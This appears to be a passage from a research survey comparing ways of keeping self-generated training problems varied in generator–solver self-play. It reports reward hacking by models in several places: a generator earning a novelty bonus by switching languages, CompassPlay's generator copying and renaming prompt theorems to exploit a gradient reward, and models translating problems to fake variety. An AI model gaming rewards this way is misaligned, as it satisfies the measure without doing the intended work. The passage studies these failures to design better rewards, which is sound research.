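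Replacing the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences lowered the first figure to 22.5%, below the result for GRPO with no diversity reward. The model had learned to earn the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. The classifier was clearly better than this count, but Li, Zhang and colleagues don't compare it with plain embedding distance.

DARLING rewards different solutions to one problem, but a generator's reward could use a similar classifier to compare solutions to different problems, since the solver already writes those solutions. This would take more compute than using an encoder, which reads each problem only once. A classifier that reads two solutions together needs 1.28 million judgements to compare 128 new problems with 10,000 stored ones. Judging only the encoder's closest matches, as Rashid and Kellis did, would reduce that number.

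*OCNR*, also presented at ICML 2026, trains a detector on earlier practice problems and bases a novelty reward on whether the detector classifies a new problem as similar to them. This avoids judging every pair of problems separately, but the detector still has to learn which differences matter.

### Comparing what problems teach

The most direct way to define a repeat is by its effect on the model that trains on it. An example's training gradient lists how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error on that example. If two problems have similar gradients, a small training step on one should also reduce the error on the other.

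In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) used gradients to measure the diversity of training sets. They used a model with half a billion parameters to compute a gradient for each problem and its solution, then scaled each gradient to length 1 and compressed it to 1,024 entries. They calculated the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct items, from the similarities between these gradients.

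They compared this with other measures by training copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on sets of 100,000 generated problems and testing them on seven unfamiliar mathematics tests. The table gives the rank correlation between each diversity measure and the test results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the training sets in the same order as the test results did.

| Measure of diversity | Rank correlation with accuracy |
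|---|---|
| Vendi score from gradients | 0.899 |
| Variety of skills, labelled by language models | 0.812 |
| Vendi score from text embeddings | 0.754 |
| Average distance between text embeddings | 0.751 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.736 |

Text embeddings were useful, but only slightly more useful than counting word pairs, even though the encoder had 7 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues then tested whether the embeddings reflected the problems' stories. They generated one set of problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, which are short descriptions of people that shape a problem's setting. They generated another set from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first set should therefore have more varied solution methods, and the second more varied stories.

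| Measure, for 10,000 problems | Varied methods | Varied stories |
|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy on unfamiliar tests (%) | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| Vendi score from gradients | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi score from text embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |

The set with varied methods was much better for training, but the other set scored higher on text-embedding diversity. With 50,000 problems, the two diversity scores were nearly equal, at 30.8 and 31.2, but the gap in accuracy was even wider. This is the clearest evidence that a novelty reward based on text embeddings could favour problems that are less useful for training. However, the training sets were fixed, and the model learned by imitating written solutions rather than by reinforcement learning.

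Jung and colleagues also used gradients to choose new problems. They grouped the existing problems by gradient and kept a new one only if it fell in a group with few problems. Accuracy kept rising past 100,000 problems, while adding problems generated with ordinary prompts or personas stopped improving accuracy between 50,000 and 100,000. The generator never trained on the gradient score, so it could not learn to exploit it.

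### Renamed copies under a gradient reward

*CompassPlay* (September 2026) trains the generator with a reward based on the solver's gradients, but it rewards similarity instead of difference. The reward is the cosine similarity between the solver's gradient on a new problem and its gradient on reference problems, so problems that should help with the reference tasks score higher.

One experiment used theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every proof. The prompt showed the generator a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient on that proof was the reference to match. The easiest way to do so was to write the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, meaning they shared more than 80% of their words and symbols with the theorem in the prompt. With a reward for difficulty alone, the share of near-copies was below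 1% by iteration 40.

At iteration 39, 77.5% of the theorems were identical to the original after a program standardised the names of theorems and variables. Renamed copies evidently still earned the alignment reward. This suggests that gradients could also help detect renamed repeats, though the experiment didn't test that.

To stop the copying, *CompassPlay* multiplies the alignment reward by 1 − *J*, where *J* is the number of distinct words and symbols that appear in both theorems, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The fraction of near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150.

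The solver benefited slightly. After 150 iterations, it had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Up to iteration 115, the combined reward led the difficulty reward by an average of 13.6 theorems, while the novelty factor alone trailed it by 7.9. Each method had only one run, so these small differences are uncertain.

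Renaming can partly evade the factor because it changes the words being counted. Suppose a theorem has ten distinct words and symbols, and a copy renames three of them. Together they have 13 distinct terms and share 7, so *J* is 0.54 and the copy keeps 46% of its alignment reward, while an exact copy keeps nothing. A new theorem with half the copy's alignment and a *J* of 0.30 would keep 70% of its reward but still earn less than the renamed copy.

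The generator made little use of renaming. At iteration 40, 1.0% of its theorems were pure renamings. But 4.5% were at least 90% identical after standardising the names, while the ordinary count found only 1.5% above its looser limit of 80%. The later figures of below 0.5% use the ordinary count, so renaming could have become more common after iteration 40 without showing up in them. Standardising the names before calculating *J* would remove most of the reward for renaming.

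## Can topics stay broad without a novelty reward?

Most alternatives to the reward-based remedies above change the generator's input. R-Zero's generator reads the same prompt every time, so one topic can take up a larger share of the responses only if others take up less. If each prompt instead contains a different document or example problem, the program that picks them largely determines the mix of topics. Training can then mainly shift probability between problems that fit the same prompt.

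Most of the evidence for these methods is about the solver's accuracy. SPARQ gives the most detailed count of topics, and its most varied set of problems did not produce the best solver.

### Showing the generator its own past problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a few past tasks in the generator's prompt and ask for a different one. They pick the past tasks at random from a store of the model's valid tasks, which grew from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The solver has to predict a short Python program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system runs each program to get the correct answer, so it doesn't need a majority vote.

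A prompt can show only a tiny part of a large store of tasks. If the store holds 10,000 tasks and the prompt shows six, each task has a 0.06% chance of appearing, so the generator can easily repeat one it hasn't been shown. The generator's reward also depends only on difficulty and format, so ignoring the request for something different doesn't lower it. And because the examples are the generator's own work, they become less varied if its tasks do.

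The examples still helped. When Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a fixed prompt for two of the three task types, a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 33.1 and its coding average from 55.2 to 54.4. They suggest that the examples may have increased diversity and coverage, but they report only accuracy for this comparison. The examples could also have helped by giving the generator past programs to build on. Zhao and colleagues list diversity rewards for both the generator and the solver among their ideas for future work.

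### Adding human-written examples

R-Few, by Yu and colleagues, keeps R-Zero's loop but includes up to five human-written examples in each of the generator's prompts. The examples come from a pool of roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions from the web. The solver also trains on the questions in this pool.

The number of different two-word sequences in R-Few's problems stayed stable during training, while in R-Zero's it fell sharply. R-Few's problems also didn't grow longer, so length can't explain the result. But this measures only variety in wording, and new examples in every prompt could give the generator new vocabulary without leading it to new methods.

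With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Few averaged 55.1 on nine tests with the smaller set of examples and 56.7 with the larger one, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. Some of that gain may come from training the solver on human questions, and Yu and colleagues didn't test a version that used the questions only in the generator's prompts. A version with an untrained generator averaged 68.0 in mathematics instead of 71.0 (the paper's text gives a drop of 1.9 points), so human examples alone didn't make up for the lack of generator training.

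Yu and colleagues also describe a reward for problems whose embeddings are close to those of the human examples, which is the opposite of a novelty reward. This term is missing from their printed formula, so it is unclear whether they used it in their experiments.

### Writing problems from documents

In SPICE, Liu and colleagues give the generator a passage from one of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical. The generator writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver sees only the question.

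The program picks documents at random, so the generator can't gain by choosing a favourite subject. It can still turn different documents into the same kind of problem. One passage in the paper gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50, the generator simply asked for the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it described an alien planet whose moon appears exactly as large as its star. The moon is 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away, the star is 1,391,000 km wide, and the question is how far away the star is:

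$$374{,}000\times\frac{1{,}391{,}000}{3{,}475}\approx 149.7\text{ million km}.$$

The later question is clearly harder, but solving it requires only a proportion, and a passage about maps or recipes could lead to a question with the same calculation.

Liu and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy averaged 43.9 across mathematics and general reasoning with the documents and 40.7 without them. But the documents supply answers as well as topics, so the gain may come from more reliable answers rather than broader topics. Using the documents only for the questions and a majority vote for the answers would separate the two effects.

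The choice of documents also affected what the solver learned:

| Documents | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The untrained model averaged 27.9 on general reasoning, so training on mathematical documents alone raised that average by only about 2 points. Mixing in general documents added another 5 points but lowered the mathematics average by nearly 3. A wider range of subjects therefore isn't necessarily better for a solver that will be used for only one of them.

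### Modifying problems in an archive

Another approach is to start with human-written problems and have a model modify them. The usual method is MAP-Elites, which comes from evolutionary computation. It sorts problems into categories and keeps the best ones in each, so a popular category can't crowd out the others.

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) started with 7,500 training problems from MATH. It kept its 27-billion-parameter generator fixed, so no reward could push the generator towards particular topics. A 9-billion-parameter solver then learned by imitating its own successful solutions. To measure coverage, *SPARQ* used a language model to label each problem with up to three of 100 skills, such as algebra or polynomial factoring.

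The simplest version of SPARQ always modified one of the original problems, chosen at random. The most diverse version chose evenly among combinations of skills and could also modify its own earlier problems.

| Measure | Simplest version | Most diverse version |
|---|---|---|
| Skill combinations in 100,000 generated problems | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| Skill combinations in the training data | 2,000 | 3,000 |
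| Solver's final accuracy on MATH (%) | 47 | 44 |

The most diverse version had 50% more skill combinations in its training data, but its solver was less accurate. Havrilla and colleagues suspect this was because of how it chose problems to modify. It favoured difficult ones, which were more likely to have wrong answers, and modifying a flawed problem tends to produce more flawed problems. The simplest version avoided this by always modifying the original problems. It also produced usable problems more consistently.

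A second experiment by Havrilla and colleagues better isolates the effect of variety. They selected training sets of equal size from the simplest version's problems, either at random or for a variety of skills. The varied set didn't improve accuracy on MATH over the random one. On AIME, though, the solver trained on the varied set solved 25% of the problems at least once in 96 attempts, compared with 19% for the random set, a difference of about two problems out of each year's 30.

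*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) updates an archive of problems while a 7-billion-parameter model trains. The archive starts with school word problems, grouped into eight story settings such as economic, recreational and scientific. The program picks a good problem and a setting in which the archive is weak, then has the model rewrite the problem for that setting. The new problem enters the archive if its solve rate is closer to one half than that of the problem it would replace.

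One version of DéjàQ changes only a problem's story, so it produces reworded repeats by design. In one original problem, fog covers 9 miles of a city every 256 minutes, and the task is to find how long it takes to cover 72 miles. The answer is 8 × 256 = 2,048 minutes. The rewritten problem has artificial fog in a scientific experiment and kilometres instead of miles, but the calculation is the same.

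A fuller version can also add irrelevant sentences or change the mathematics. In one result, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows uniformly to half that speed by the far side of the city. If the speed falls steadily over time, it averages 48 miles per 256 minutes, and the answer is 384 minutes.

Training on the reworded repeats improved accuracy on similar problems, but there is no sign here that it helps with other kinds. On a slightly harder set of school problems, accuracy rose from 77.4% before training to 84.1% with new stories alone and 83.7% with the fuller version. Training on problems drawn at random from the original set lowered it to 63.4%. On MATH-500, accuracy was 68.0% before training, 67.4% with new stories alone and 69.6% with the fuller version. These differences are within the margin of error of about 4 points.

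Many of DéjàQ's problems were also invalid. Using GPT-5-mini as the judge, Röpke and colleagues estimated that 22% were invalid when the untrained model changed only the stories, and 44% when it could make every kind of change. With the trained models, the shares were 36% and 37%, and the problems with the best solve rates were more likely than others to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suspect that new, correct problems become harder to find as the solver improves, because DéjàQ trains the model only to solve problems, not to write them. They also saw smaller models add unwanted variety by translating problems into Spanish or mixing English and Spanish.

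### Rewarding improvement on real problems

SOAR (Sundaram et al., 2026) changes the reward without measuring similarity. According to *CompassPlay*, SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of generated problems, then tests the copy on reference problems. The copy's gain in accuracy is the reward for the whole group.

A group of repeats should earn little, because the solver has already learned most of what it can from them. But a new topic also earns little if it doesn't help with the reference problems, so the reward encourages breadth only as far as those problems require it. A few repeats in a useful group can also go unpenalized, because every problem in the group gets the same reward.

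*CompassPlay* reports a single run of a new implementation of SOAR. Each step required 16 training runs, which produced only two to four different reward values for 256 problems. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, while *CompassPlay*'s method completed 200 steps in 95 GPU-hours. The comparison covers only accuracy and compute, so we can't tell from it how SOAR affects the range of topics.

### Data, limits and failures

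The methods need very different amounts of outside data, and the data often sets the limit on topics.

| Method | Outside data | What limits the topics | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | One trivial program | Programs the model can already write | The examples narrow along with the generator |
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 questions | The examples and the model's own knowledge | New wording for old methods |
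| SPICE | 20,000 documents | Subjects in the documents | The same kind of question about every document |
| SPARQ | 7,500 competition problems | Changes the model can make to them | Flawed problems lead to more flawed problems |
| DéjàQ | School word problems | Changes the model can make to them | New stories count as variety |
| SOAR | Reference problems | Topics that help with those problems | Useful topics disappear if the test misses their benefit |

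### Comparisons with embedding rewards

OpenSIR's ablation comes closest to a controlled comparison between an embedding reward and one of these alternatives. Its prompt, like Absolute Zero's, contains an earlier problem and asks for a different one. Adding the distance reward to this prompt nearly doubled the number of concepts, so the prompt alone was not a substitute for the reward in that system. But OpenSIR includes only one past problem at a time, and a prompt with several might have done better.

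Prism's accuracy table includes SPICE, but the comparison isn't controlled. SPICE's score on AIME 2025, for example, is the one Liu and colleagues published. They trained SPICE for 640 steps, while Prism's solver trained for 80, and the systems also use different rewards, prompts and sources of answers. The difference in scores therefore can't show whether using documents works better than rewarding rare clusters.

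Some of the other comparisons are fairer, but they don't involve embedding rewards. Liu and colleagues reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero. Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero but took the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from Liu and colleagues' paper. R-Zero penalises only shared wording, so beating it doesn't show that human examples or documents are better than an embedding reward.

The approaches can also work together. A SPICE generator could earn a novelty reward for writing problems that need a different solution method from its earlier ones. The documents would vary the subject, and the reward would discourage the generator from turning every subject into a question about proportions.

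### Does the generator need outside material?

Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't keep improving by practicing on problems it makes up by itself. The generator and solver know the same things, so the generator can teach the solver little that is new, and mistakes build up when no outside source corrects them. They argue that even a method that keeps the problems varied is limited to what the model learned before this training began.

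The formula for the trained generator's probabilities supports a narrow version of this argument. Training multiplies each topic's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a topic with zero probability stays at zero. A rare topic can still grow a lot. With β = 0.01, a topic that starts at 0.1% of problems and earns 0.05 more reward than the others would end up at about 13%. The dependence on starting probability therefore matters most for topics the model never writes about, or writes about too rarely for training to reinforce them.

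R-Zero's collapse happened well within that limit. Prism's analysis found that the untrained base model covered more topics than R-Zero did, so recovering the lost variety shouldn't require outside material. OpenSIR's 500-step run fits Liu and colleagues' view better. Its range of topics narrowed again despite the distance reward, possibly because the generator had already covered most of the topics it could produce.

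Zhao and colleagues argue, by contrast, that relying only on tasks designed by people could limit what a model learns, especially if AI comes to surpass human ability. Experiments with small models and school or competition mathematics can't test that prediction, but they can test the more immediate concern that outside examples restrict the generator to the topics those examples cover.

There is some evidence that the choice of source material affects what the solver learns. When Yu and colleagues took R-Few's human examples from a single subject, the solver usually improved most in that subject, although mathematics examples also helped in many others. SPICE's results varied similarly with its documents. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets developers steer what the model learns. But R-Few's solver also trains on the human examples, so the effect may not come from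 the generator.

An example in the prompt doesn't necessarily lead to copying. In *CompassPlay*'s theorem experiment, the generator copied the theorem in its prompt when the reward favoured similar gradients, but rarely when the reward depended on difficulty.

Outside material should widen coverage when it is more varied than what the generator would write without it. A large collection of documents would probably help a generator that keeps returning to polynomial division. A small set of school word problems might not help a model of the same size that already knows some calculus and probability.
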